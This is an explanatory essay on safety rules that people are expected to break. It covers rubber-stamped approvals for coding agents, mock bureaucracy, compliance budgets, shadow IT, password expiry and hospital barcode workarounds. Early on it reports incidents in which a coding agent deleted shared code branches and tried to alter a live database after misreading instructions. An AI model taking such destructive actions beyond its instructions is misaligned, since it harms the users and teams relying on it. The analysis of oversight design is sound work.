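# Safety Policies That Users Are Expected to Get Around

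## What is a rule that people are expected to break?

Many workplace safety rules depend on people following them when nobody is watching. Employers tell staff not to share passwords, send work files to a private email account or prop open the fire door. The people who write these rules often know that many employees will ignore them. Sociologists were already studying such rules in factories in the 1940s. Interest in the subject has returned because companies now have to decide what rules to set for AI *agents*, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or using websites.

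In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software company gives its engineers a coding agent, and its policy requires them to read and approve every proposed action before the action runs. In one afternoon the agent proposes two hundred actions, nearly all of them harmless, such as listing files or running tests. By the end of the first week, the engineers approve actions without reading them. Their manager knows this because the manager does it too. The security team also knows, but the policy stays in the handbook.

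The policy responds to a real risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the AI company in which its coding agent, Claude Code, deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter the structure of a live database. A person who read the agent's requests carefully might have stopped either action. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

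The company in the example has written an *unenforceable prohibition*, a rule against something (here, approving without reading) that the rule-maker can neither prevent nor reliably detect at a cost it is willing to pay. The company could have a second engineer sit beside each engineer and read the requests aloud, but that would cost more than the agent saves. Enforceability therefore depends on budgets as well as technology, and an unenforceable rule can become enforceable when monitoring gets cheaper.

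Employees usually respond to such a rule with a *workaround*, a way of doing the task that avoids the rule or control, generally without meaning any harm. A workaround that uses a device or program the organisation has not approved or does not know about is usually called *shadow IT*, or *shadow AI* if it uses an AI tool. Security researchers explain part of this behaviour by a *compliance budget*, the limited effort a person will spend on following rules that do not help with their task.

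### How an agent asks for permission

A *permission prompt* is a request for a person to approve an agent's next action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings in March 2026 produced one for every file write and every command. Prompts this frequent cause *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention as they approve many requests, most of them harmless.

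Users can reduce the number of prompts with an *allow rule*, a saved setting that lets the agent run a class of commands without asking again. A narrow rule might cover one project's tests, while a broad one might cover any program written in Python, which would let the agent do almost anything. *Bypass mode* removes all permission prompts except a few kept as a last safeguard. The command that turns it on in Claude Code includes the word "dangerously".

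A *sandbox* is a technical boundary on the files, network and systems that an agent can reach. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the operating system enforces the boundary, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that any program the agent starts inherits the same limits. Prompts control whether an action runs at all, and sandboxes limit the damage it can do once it is running. A user can have one without the other, and Codex's "full access" setting removes both.

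More recently the AI companies have added an *automatic reviewer*, a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Interactive sessions in Claude Code now usually start in Anthropic's version, called auto mode, so a company that wants its engineers to approve each action themselves has to set that up deliberately. It can do so through *managed settings*, which individual users cannot change and which let an administrator switch off auto mode, bypass mode or both. All of these settings adjust *agent autonomy*, which is how much an agent may do before a person has to approve or review it.

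### What stands behind the rule

The policy in the example contains two rules: engineers must approve each action, and they must read it first. With bypass mode and auto mode switched off and broad allow rules forbidden, software can largely ensure that engineers approve each action, but no setting can ensure that they read it.

It helps to sort rules by what happens when somebody tries to break them. Software blocks some attempts. OpenAI requires the agents its own staff use to stay inside the sandbox, and the configuration permits only two modes, neither of them full access, even if an engineer is in a hurry. Software enforcement can still have gaps, depending on what the software checks. Claude Code checks for commands that would delete a user's home directory or similar critical locations, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and does not replace a control in the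 operating system, which limits what a command can touch whether or not anything recognises it as dangerous.

With other rules nothing stops the breach, but the breach leaves a trace. Programmers keep their code under version control, which records each change and lets them reverse it. That is one reason why auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review: someone can inspect the edits later. A trace does nothing by itself, though. Somebody has to look at it and then be willing to act. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, point out that monitoring for breaches of security policy is expensive, that where most people break a rule there are too many of them to discipline, and that sanctions nobody applies do not deter. A rule whose breach is detectable on paper can become unenforceable this way without anyone changing a word of it. (The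 *shadow security* of their title means protective measures that employees devise for themselves when they think the official ones cannot be followed.)

The remaining rules depend on honesty or attention. A ban on typing customer data into a chatbot on one's own phone depends on honesty. The duty to read every prompt depends on attention, which is less reliable in one respect, because people can lose it without deciding to. An engineer who stopped reading an hour ago may sincerely believe she is still checking. A log of approvals can't show whether she is, since careful and careless approvals produce the same entry. Most unenforceable prohibitions depend on honesty or attention in this way. The rest leave evidence when broken, but nobody pays to examine it.

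### Why anyone writes such a rule

The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner led a team that studied a gypsum mine and factory in the late 1940s. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), he used the term "mock bureaucracy" for the pattern in which managers do not enforce the rules and workers do not obey them. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) gives the no-smoking rules of the 1950s as an example. Gouldner contrasted mock bureaucracy with "representative" bureaucracy, where a rule serves both managers and workers and both uphold it, and with "punishment-centred" bureaucracy, where one party uses a rule to discipline the other and the other resists.

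A workplace can move from one pattern to another. When a lenient manager left the gypsum plant, his successor introduced closer supervision and formal discipline, and the mock pattern was replaced by the punishment-centred one. Gouldner thought that the pattern depended on whose interests a rule affected. Adler and Borys find this of little practical help, because the pattern often shapes those interests. That seems right for coding agents. Engineers have no obvious disagreement with their employer about whether the agent should delete a database, but they develop one when the rule against it interrupts them two hundred times in an afternoon.

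Mock bureaucracy, in which nobody enforces a rule, overlaps with unenforceable prohibition, in which nobody can enforce it without unacceptable drawbacks, but the two need different remedies. *Patterns of 'Mock Bureaucracy' in Mining Disasters* (Hynes and Prasad, 1997) uses the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992, to illustrate how disasters follow from the open violation of safety rules. Those rules could have worked, because inspectors had the power to apply them. The inquiry found two of the inspectors "markedly derelict", according to The Northern Miner's *Westray's bitter legacy*, and its judge, Justice Richard, concluded that regulations are worthless when managers ignore them and an apathetic inspectorate is in charge of enforcement. The remedy in a case like Westray is to enforce the rules. That remedy isn't available for the engineer who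 clicks without reading, because more pressure may simply produce faster clicking.

The best-known explanation of why a sensible organisation would keep rules it expects people to break comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*. They argue that organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency to survive. Legitimacy here is the belief among regulators, funders, customers and staff that the organisation is properly run, and organisations earn it by adopting the departments and procedures they are supposed to have. Meyer and Rowan list safety departments among the units that get credit whether or not they measurably contribute to output. But general procedures often fit badly with the actual work, so enforcing them to the letter would reduce output, and measuring how far the work departs from them would document the organisation's own failure.

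Organisations therefore let their formal rules diverge from the actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". The rules stay in place, people do the work as it needs to be done, and inspections become ceremonial. Managers delegate activities to professionals and stay out of the details. Goals become so vague that nobody can miss them. Hospitals, for example, undertake to treat patients, not to cure them. Performance data disappear or are never collected. This arrangement holds because insiders and outsiders follow a "logic of confidence", assuming good faith and politely overlooking anomalies. The security team in the example does this when it knows about the clicking and does not ask about it.

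The theory also predicts that decoupling will be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, so its maker's performance counts, but it is much harder to check whether a school has educated somebody. Safety is mostly like schooling in this respect, because its product is an accident that did not happen. Meyer and Rowan support their theoretical argument with examples, mainly from schools and hospitals, but do not measure how common decoupling is. Their theory explains why an ineffective rule survives, but it cannot be used to determine whether a given rule is ineffective. Adler and Borys set this whole line of work aside for the similar reason that it explains little about how rules affect the employees under them.

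The idea of a mock rule helps explain several motives that otherwise look like hypocrisy. One is the wish to shift blame. If the agent wipes a database, the company can point to a log showing that an engineer approved the command and a policy that required the engineer to read it first. This moves responsibility from the company to the employee without reducing the risk. Software makers do something comparable openly. The first time a user starts an interactive session with Claude Code's bypass mode enabled, Anthropic shows a warning that asks the user to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. Anyone who declines cannot continue in that session. The warning offers a real choice, so it is not a mock rule, but it shows how a step that blocks no particular action can still settle in advance who is responsible.

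The auditor wants to know whether a human reviews what the agent does. "Yes, our policy requires it" is a satisfactory answer, and it is much easier to give than evidence that the review catches anything. Meyer and Rowan mention that governments may pay defence contractors for following the agreed procedure even when the product does not work.

A rule can also express a value. By telling engineers to read every action, a company shows that it holds them responsible for preventing the agent's mistakes, and some of them will behave differently as a result. That is a respectable part of the case for keeping weak rules. A less respectable motive is delay. A company that cannot yet decide between a sandbox, an automatic reviewer and no agent at all can require human approval "for now" and postpone the argument. Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that cope with unworkable arrangements by promising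 reform, and they point out that such a promise more or less admits that the present system is not the proper one.

### The break-even test

Whichever of these motives a company has, a ban can backfire, and even one adopted purely to please an auditor can reduce harm. The effect depends on how much of the banned activity continues and how dangerous it becomes once people have to hide it.

Suppose employees use a tool openly, and set the total harm from that use at 1. The employer then bans the tool. A share *v* of the use continues, and each continuing use does *r* times the harm of an open one. Total harm under the ban is *v* × *r*, so the ban reduces harm only when *r* is below 1/*v*.

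The numbers from here on are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a ban stops 40% of use (*v* = 0.6). If hidden use is no more dangerous than open use, harm falls to 60% of its level without the ban. If each hidden use is 1.5 times as harmful (*r* = 1.5), harm falls by only 10%. Once *r* exceeds about 1.67, the employer would have done better without a ban.

*r* might be above 1 for two different reasons. The first is selection. The people who obey a ban may be the careful ones, whose use was doing little harm. If the 40% of uses that stop were all harmless, the same total harm is spread over the remaining 60%, so *r* is 1/0.6 and the ban has achieved nothing. Selection alone cannot make a ban backfire, because removing some uses and leaving the others unchanged cannot increase the total harm. The second reason is that concealment itself may add danger, and a ban can make matters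 worse only if it does. For example, an employee might switch from a company account with security controls to a private one without them, or keep quiet about a leak because reporting it would mean admitting they broke the ban. Anyone who claims that a ban does more harm than good needs evidence of this kind of added danger, not just evidence that reckless people ignore the ban.

*r* can also be below 1, because someone who breaks a rule may do so only for small jobs, or may take extra care to avoid getting caught.

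Besides banning or permitting a practice, employers can offer a safer, approved alternative, such as a company account with logging to replace private accounts, or a *bring your own device* (BYOD) scheme. Under BYOD, staff use their own phones and computers for work, subject to some security conditions. Suppose 80% of use moves to an approved alternative, where each use does 0.3 times the original harm, and 20% stays hidden, where each use does 1.5 times the original harm.

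| Policy (illustrative) | Calculation | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open use, no rule | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| Ban, hidden use 1.5 times as harmful | 0.6 × 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Ban, hidden use twice as harmful | 0.6 × 2 | 1.20 |
| Approved route, remainder hidden | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.5 | 0.54 |

The approved route leads to much less harm than the ban, even though it has not stopped anyone from using the tool. More than half of the remaining harm comes from the fifth of use that is still hidden.

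That result depends on the inputs, but it holds for a fairly wide range of them. If the other numbers stay the same, the approved route does less harm than the ban's 0.9 as long as more than half of all use moves to it, or as long as each approved use does less than three-quarters of the original harm. An official route will probably also attract people who never used the tool before, but in this example their use would have to exceed the entire original use by a fifth to cancel the advantage. The comparison is much less favourable if the "safer" route is not actually safer, and an employer who has just paid for it is poorly placed to judge whether it is.

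The engineers who click without reading fit the same scheme. The banned use is running actions that nobody has read, and the approved route might be a sandbox with an automatic reviewer. Here *r* could be above 1 for a slightly different reason. A company that believes a person is checking each action may skip the sandbox it would otherwise have required.

The test measures harm but not the value of the work that a ban prevents, so a ban can pass even when the lost work is worth more than the harm avoided. It also relies on averages, which can mislead if most of the danger lies in one rare catastrophe. A year of ordinary incidents will then give a poor estimate of *r*, and an employer might reasonably accept more minor harm to lower the chance of the catastrophe.

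To apply it, an employer needs to know how much people used the tool before the ban, how much they use it now, and how much harm a typical use does when it is open, when it is hidden, and when it goes through the approved route. Records can supply some of this, but the share of use that is hidden is the hardest part to measure. Company monitoring covers company devices and networks, which people hiding their use will avoid, and surveys depend on people admitting that they are breaking a rule.

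The study by Kirlappos and colleagues illustrates how much care it can take to learn about workarounds. They analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company, each lasting about 50 minutes. The company's head of information security had encouraged staff to take part and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up. The interviewers asked only about people's experience of the security policies and did not press for confessions. They heard about many workarounds, usually invisible to senior management and the official security staff. Because the participants were volunteers from a single firm who answered a newsletter, the interviews can show that hidden practices exist and why, but not what share of all activity they make up. Kirlappos and colleagues also warn that a lack of complaints does not mean security is working as the organisation specified.

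The likely errors also make the ban look more effective than it is. Hidden use goes uncounted and accidents in it go unreported, so the employer underestimates both *v* and *r*. If the true values are 0.6 and 1.8, the ban raises harm by 8%. But an employer who sees only two-thirds of the hidden use, and judges it no worse than open use, will get 0.4 and conclude that the ban has cut harm by 60%. It is safer to start with a plausible value of *r* and work out how much use the ban must stop. For example, if hidden use is one and a half times as harmful as open use, a ban has to stop more than a third of all use to reduce harm. The employer can then ask what evidence it has that the ban has stopped that much.

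## Why do careful people get around security rules?

Security managers have traditionally blamed rule-breaking on ignorance or disobedience. If they are right, an employer who finds that too many staff still use something it has banned should explain the ban better or retrain everyone. In the 1990s, researchers at University College London began asking staff why they broke security rules, starting with those on passwords.

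In *Making Passwords Secure and Usable*, Adams, Sasse and Lunt (1997) used questionnaires and interviews to study how people viewed the passwords they had to use. Many reported problems, which were linked to how many passwords they had and how often they used them. Whether people followed the rules depended on how secure they thought the system was, how sensitive they thought the information was, and whether the rules suited the way they worked.

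*Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, drew on a study at the telecoms company BT, where the cost of resetting passwords was escalating. The study found, according to Sasse's later summary in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, that BT's staff could not cope with the workload the policies created, got around the security, and did not understand the threats. Training might help staff understand the threats, but it does not reduce the workload, such as having to remember twenty random passwords.

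Password rules that look reasonable separately can be hard to follow together. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) lists the usual ones: make the password long, mix in digits and symbols, avoid dictionary words, don't write it down, don't share it, change it often and never use it on two sites. The paper also cites an estimate that a typical user had 25 accounts but only six or seven passwords, each used on about four sites. To stop reusing passwords, that user would have to remember about four times as many. Most people can only manage that by writing them down, which breaks another rule.

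People also break security rules to get their work done. A team may need a file from the account of a colleague who is on holiday, and the quickest way to get it is to ask for the password. In some companies, even IT support staff ask users for passwords, because they have no other way into the machines. Employees there have little chance of recognising a caller who is only pretending to be from IT.

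### Effort as a budget

Employees have to follow other rules besides those about passwords. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two companies about why they did or did not comply with security policies, and introduced the idea of a compliance budget.

In their account, an employee who meets a security rule weighs the burden of following it against the benefit, both personally and for the organisation. The burden might be time, mental effort or an interrupted task. Employees go by how large the burden seems to them, which can differ a good deal from the measured time. Logging in again takes the same ten seconds at the start of the day as it does in front of a customer, but it feels much more burdensome when the customer is waiting.

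Employees follow a rule if it seems worth the trouble. They will also put up with some rules that don't seem worth it, but each of these uses up part of their tolerance, or compliance budget. Once the total trouble from these rules reaches a threshold, compliance falls.

Suppose an engineer will tolerate 15 minutes a day of security work that doesn't help with her own tasks (the numbers here are invented). Connecting through the company's VPN (an encrypted link to its internal systems) takes six minutes, using an encrypted memory stick takes five, and locking her screen takes two, for a total of 13. The security team then requires a confidentiality label on every email, which takes another four minutes and puts her over the limit. She has to drop something, and she chooses what. Everyone who gets her emails can see if a label is missing, but nobody checks her memory stick, so she goes back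 to an unencrypted one. The security team sees labels on all the emails and counts the new rule as a success.

The drawbacks of a new rule include any drop in compliance with other rules, which the team that introduced it may never notice. Herley compares the situation to villagers overgrazing a common pasture: each piece of advice may be useful, but everyone who gives advice draws on the same users' attention, and nobody is responsible for the total. Beautement and colleagues recommend managing compliance like a financial budget. An organisation can try to change how burdensome its rules seem, and it can direct staff effort to the rules that matter most.

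Seventeen interviews can show what people weigh up, but not where the threshold lies or whether compliance falls suddenly or gradually once people reach it. The comparison with money is also limited, because some security habits become automatic and probably stop taking noticeable effort. Other researchers have still found the idea useful. Moore, Grzenia and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, built a compliance budget into a game-theoretic model of employees who break policy without malice. But they assumed the budget exists, so their model is not further evidence that employees have one.

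### Is the advice worth the effort?

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, went further, arguing that even a person with effort to spare may be right to ignore security advice, because following it can be a greater burden than the attacks it prevents.

In one calculation, Herley compared the time lost to phishing, in which criminals copy a real website to collect people's passwords, with the time needed to follow the standard advice to check web addresses carefully. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences. Averaged over all users, that comes to 0.0037 × 10 × 60, or about 2.2 minutes a year. A user who spends one minute a day checking addresses spends 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much time as the advice would save even if it worked perfectly.

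To break even, the checking could take no more than about 0.36 seconds a day if it removed the risk altogether, or about 0.18 seconds if it halved the risk. Herley mistakenly gives the 0.36-second figure for advice that halves the risk.

The calculation leaves out stolen money, mainly because American banks generally refunded it. Including it would change little, since Herley estimated US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online.

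The conclusion can hold despite a large error in either the checking time or the number of phishing victims, but not in both. If checking takes five seconds a day instead of a minute, it still costs about 14 times as much as phishing does. If checking takes a minute but phishing catches ten times as many people, checking still costs 16 times as much. With both changes, the two costs are roughly equal.

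The 0.37% figure also comes from a population in which some people were already being careful. If they all stopped, more of them would become victims and phishing would be more profitable. The calculation is therefore a good argument against asking people to be more careful, but a weaker one against the care they already take.

The argument is much weaker at work. Herley's ten hours are the victim's own time, but an employee who types a password into a fake page may expose customers' records or let an attacker into the company's systems. With the same 0.37% risk, a daily minute of checking would be worth the time if each successful attack took up about 1,640 hours of people's time, roughly a working year for one person. A stolen private account will hardly ever take up that much time, but a serious break-in at a company easily could. In that case the employee does the checking and the company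 gets most of the benefit, so ignoring the advice can be rational for the employee and still be bad for the company.

Herley objects that security experts argue from the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. For phishing, he says, the worst case is about 270 times as bad as the average. His objection is fair for frequent, modest losses, since people see enough of them to judge the risk. It works less well for rare and very large ones. An engineer who has approved a thousand harmless commands from a coding agent is right to conclude that the typical command is harmless, but that experience teaches very little about the rare command that deletes a database.

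Herley's other well-known example is closer to the engineer's situation. Browsers warn users when a website's certificate, which is supposed to prove the site's identity, is out of date or does not match. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates, and he cites research suggesting that repeated false alarms train users to ignore them. But he also points out that criminals avoided faulty certificates so as not to trigger the warning. The warnings may therefore keep some attackers away even if they never catch any, and Herley does not propose abolishing certificates.

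Calling this behaviour rational is a strong claim. Herley infers from users' behaviour that they have found the advice takes too much effort, but people who have never heard the advice behave the same way. Staff in the BT study understood the threats poorly. People can make a sensible choice for bad reasons, and may keep making it after the threat has changed. Herley says that much of the advice would be beneficial if following it took no effort, and he cautions readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

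### Breaking the rule and protecting the data

So far, employees have been described as either complying or not complying. Kirlappos and colleagues made the same assumption when they first analysed their 118 interviews at a multinational company. They sorted the reasons for non-compliance into three groups: some employees did not know about the risk or the rule, some found the rule too burdensome, and some could not follow it because the official mechanism did not work for them. But the researchers kept finding employees who broke a rule and then tried to protect the information in some other way. They went back through the interviews to study this behaviour, which they called shadow security.

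The 118 participants held lower and middle-ranking jobs in Britain or the United States, in departments such as customer service, finance and network maintenance. All of them knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Fifteen did so without knowing of any policy that applied. Some enforced good habits on each other. In one team, a colleague would swap the mouse buttons and turn the display upside down on any computer left unlocked.

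One participant, for example, did not have the encrypted memory stick that policy required for moving files, and so copied them to an ordinary stick, moved them across and then deleted them. The participant admitted that this "isn't perfect" but said it was quicker than following the policy.

| Obstacle | What employees did | Participants who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or unreliable VPN | Kept working copies of files on their laptops | 12 |
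| Long waits for access to systems | Used colleagues' logins | 13 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down and tried to protect the paper | 37 |
| Security controls that blocked the task | Found unofficial ways through, such as asking senders to disguise the file type | 43 |

One participant described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems and got it when he was about to leave. Until then he used other people's logins. Enforcing the rule against sharing logins would have left him unable to work.

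The counts include only what participants happened to mention, so a participant who never mentioned writing down passwords may still have done so.

The examples also vary in how much security they provide. Somebody who writes down passwords and keeps the paper safe has replaced one protection with another, which may work quite well against a distant attacker, but disguising a file to get it past a filter only removes a protection. Kirlappos and colleagues group both under shadow security, which makes the category look somewhat more responsible than it is. Even a well-meant measure can fail. One person relied on deleting a file from a memory stick, which does not stop an attacker from recovering it, and the researchers did not know whether the person knew this. They worry that such measures give a false sense of security, because employees understand only some of the risks their organisation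 faces.

Managers played a large part in how employees handled security. Fifty-seven participants said they made sense of security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 62 complained that the organisation communicated too little. In practice, managers decided who could see which data and told their teams what was acceptable. Yet the three managers in the study said they had received no security training, and one reported teaching the team personal beliefs about security because there were no company directives to pass on. Teams therefore developed different customs, which one employee described as "not policy, my own best practice".

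Managers also had a reason to leave the workarounds alone. The company judged them and their teams on the work they completed, and the workarounds helped them complete it. Reporting the workarounds would slow the team down and probably get it into trouble.

The security department saw little of the workarounds, partly because the people closest to them benefited from them and there was no effective channel for telling security staff that a rule did not work. Some employees had tried to report problems. One raised concerns about memory sticks and about a contractor who received a laptop that still held a director's information, and got nowhere with either. In all, eight participants felt that the organisation ignored their reports. After an experience like that, an employee who finds the next rule unworkable is likely to fix the problem privately.

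Kirlappos and colleagues accept that technical controls nobody can get around may prevent shadow security, but warn that they also make staff resentful and less willing to cooperate with other rules. One employee in the study carried two company laptops because the locked one could not do everything the job required. The researchers suspected that people in this position would eventually travel with only the less restricted laptop.

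*"Shadow Security" as a Tool for the Learning Organization* (2015), a follow-up by the same researchers, reported more such practices from interviews in a different organisation. Kirlappos extended the work in a 2016 doctoral thesis that drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations. Shadow security is therefore not unique to one multinational, although two or three large organisations are still a narrow base for claims about workplaces in general.

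### Away from the office

For *Beyond the Office Walls* (2024), Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub interviewed 20 people who worked from home all or part of the week. They concluded that remote workers compare their own ideas about security with what they understand of their employer's rules and tools, and that their behaviour depends on how well the two match.

When the company's tools and rules suited people's work, they complied without much effort. One participant never used a personal computer for work because the company's machine was powerful enough for everything. When the fit was partial, some people made up their own protections. One participant used Dropbox against company policy, but chose it partly because it required a login. When the fit was poor, people tended to put convenience first. Another participant said that staff who couldn't print at home under the company's restrictions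 sent documents to their personal email and printed them from there, and called this "where the risk is".

Suspicion of monitoring and isolation could both lead people to get around the rules. One software developer used the company's VPN only occasionally, partly because it was slow and partly because the developer believed the employer was using it to watch staff. One consultant said that help was in theory always available on the company chat, but that a person working alone would try workarounds they might not have tried in the office.

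Some participants were wrong about the danger. A lawyer assumed that the public wifi in well-known coffee chains was secure and used it without a VPN. Training could fix that misunderstanding, and the research on effort does not rule out ignorance as a cause.

van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, help to separate ignorance of the rules from ignorance of the risks. They studied a large professional services firm in the Netherlands, where they analysed 450 survey responses and interviewed 32 employees about shadow IT. Depending on the kind of tool and what it was for, up to 63% of respondents said they used something outside the firm's official range. Not all of this broke the rules, because the survey included personal use, which the policy implicitly allowed.

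In the interviews, 17 people were unfamiliar with the relevant policy, but 23 named data leaks as a risk of unapproved tools. Many knew roughly what could go wrong and used the tools anyway. The most common reason, which ten people gave, was needing a function the approved software lacked. Eight mentioned habit. One manager admitted having "a good idea of what I should and should not do" but not always acting on it.

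The researchers describe ten attitudes behind such decisions, four cautious and six risk-taking, and suggest that most people combine several of them. Some employees trusted a tool because their team had used it for years without trouble. Others took less care because they assumed the firm would detect anything dangerous and warn them, though that safeguard might not exist.

One of the "cautious" attitudes, shifting the risk to someone else, is harder to accept as cautious. Eight interviewees tried this, typically by working on a client's laptop or under a client's software licence. This takes the unapproved tool off the firm's own systems and out of its records, but the client's data may be no safer than before.

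All of these studies rely heavily on what people said about themselves, and someone who broke a rule out of laziness has a reason to blame a slow network. Researchers tried to reduce the problem by promising anonymity and asking indirect questions. Alromaih and colleagues, for example, asked why "someone" might use a workaround. But they did not check the answers against computer logs, or participants' accounts of company policy against the policies themselves. Van Acken and colleagues could not link a person's survey answers to the interview, and they interviewed nobody from the IT department. None of the interview studies measured how many breaches or losses the workarounds caused. These studies give an employer good reasons to expect hidden use after a ban, but they do not provide a value for *r*, the relative harm of that use in the break-even test.

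Employees at the Dutch firm could submit a program to an online service desk, and it became an approved tool if it passed the checks. Van Acken and colleagues found that employees seldom did this. The manager whose remark gave the paper its title did not know who the IT department was, and saw a request to it as the start of a negotiation "you need to win". If IT refused, the manager would still need the program for the client's project and could no longer claim not to know it was forbidden.

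## Did stricter rules make systems safer?

A rule that many people get around may still do some good, because other people follow it and even a half-hearted workaround can hinder an attacker. Interviews are a poor way to measure this benefit, so some researchers have instead studied the passwords people chose, how nurses gave out medicines, and how users responded to browser warnings.

### Forced password changes

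Many organisations make their staff choose a new password every few months. Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2018) explain in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* that when the practice began, guessing a password could take an attacker several months of computing, so a monthly change seemed a reasonable defence. A change might also lock out an intruder who had obtained a password without the owner noticing, but only if the intruder can't work out the new password from the old one.

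Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using records from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The university made users change their passwords every three months and did not let them reuse one within a year. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character. The researchers obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that can't simply be unscrambled, but an attacker can test guesses against it. The researchers cracked 31,075 of the passwords, which gave them 7,752 accounts where they knew at least one password and had a later one to look for.

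The researchers assumed that people edit their old password instead of inventing a new one, and listed small edits such as raising a digit by one ("tar!heel1" becomes "tar!heel2"), replacing "!" with "@" or moving the numbers to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train a program to choose which edits to try first, then tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with different splits until they had tested every account.

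The program tried up to three edits in a row, chosen from 534, and found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average when it succeeded. That result applies to an attacker who can make unlimited guesses, for instance because he holds files encrypted with the new password. Websites usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses. Under that limit, the program used a shorter list of 50 edits and opened 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. The paper's better-known figure is 17% in under five guesses, but that is the average number of guesses for the accounts it opened, not a maximum.

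Users who had edited an old password before tended to do it again, and the program succeeded on 63% of their accounts. Stronger passwords did not consistently give more protection. When accounts were divided into fifths by password strength, the program broke 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next, and at least 40% of each of the three strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have put effort into one good password are unwilling to repeat that effort three months later. That would fit the idea of a compliance budget, though they say it needs further tests.

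These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the sample leaves out accounts whose passwords resisted cracking. If the attack had failed on all of those, the 41% would fall to about 31% of all the accounts. Expiry also gave some protection, since an intruder limited to five guesses lost access to 87% of the accounts. But changing a password three months later does not help against an intruder who does all the damage on the first day.

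Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, considered the other purpose of expiry, interrupting an attacker who is still guessing. Their calculation favours expiry because it assumes that every new password is completely random. An attacker who can try every possible password in a year is certain to succeed if the password doesn't change. If it changes every three months, the attacker can try only a quarter of the possibilities against each of four passwords, and the chance of guessing at least one is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. More frequent changes lower this chance towards 63%, but never below it.

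Password expiry helps even less against other attackers. An attacker who can try only 1% of the possibilities in a year has a 1% chance of finding the password without expiry and a 0.996% chance with quarterly changes. If an attacker can try every possibility in a day, they will find each new password within a day of the change.

This protection takes up a good deal of staff time. Habib and colleagues cite a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of 4,573 Department of Commerce employees, who had an average of nine work passwords each. By the survey's estimate, an employee spent 12.4 hours a year changing passwords on a 90-day schedule and 18.6 hours on a 60-day one. If all nine passwords expired each time, changing each one took about 20 minutes.

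Critics of expiry had also argued that it makes passwords worse, because tired users pick simpler ones or reuse one from another account. Zhang and colleagues could not check this because they had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry. Habib and colleagues analysed 356 survey responses from workers in many different American workplaces, and found no sign that forced changes led to either weaker or stronger passwords. The workers were describing their own habits, so this is weaker evidence than the North Carolina passwords. Still, there is less evidence that expiry weakens passwords than that it wastes time.

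NIST, which sets the standards for US government systems, changed its advice on periodic password changes in two steps. Its 2017 guidelines said that organisations "should not" require them, which in NIST's vocabulary discourages a practice without prohibiting it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B, revision 4, 2025) prohibit the requirement for any organisation that wants to conform: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." Verifiers and CSPs (credential service providers) are the organisations that check passwords and manage accounts. They must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

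The same guidelines prohibit rules that demand a mixture of character types, but they are not lenient. A password that is the only protection on an account must have at least 15 characters. The system must reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones, limit the number of failed attempts, and let people use a password manager, a program that remembers passwords for them. These requirements shift much of the work from the user's memory to software.

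The change spread slowly. Habib and colleagues noted in 2018 that the payment card industry's security standard and the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 both still recommended regular password changes. Employees had accepted the old advice too, and 82% of those in the survey agreed that password expiry made an unauthorised person less likely to get into their account.

### Barcodes and logins in hospitals

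Adding a digit to an old password leaves someone roughly as exposed as not changing it. Hospital workarounds can do more damage. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a medicine and on the patient's wristband before giving a dose, so that a computer can check the patient, medicine, dose, route and time.

*Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles, 2008) combined observation, interviews and the log of alerts nurses had overridden. The study covered five hospitals and nearly 308,000 doses. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications and 4.2% of the patients, according to *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* (Today's Hospitalist).

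The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, and many of the causes had little to do with carelessness. Some medicines had no barcode or one the scanner couldn't read, and scanning a wristband sometimes meant waking the patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged label on a medicine during the first round its writer observed with a new barcode system. The nurse copied the label from the computerised ordering system and pasted it in, so the computer compared the order with itself.

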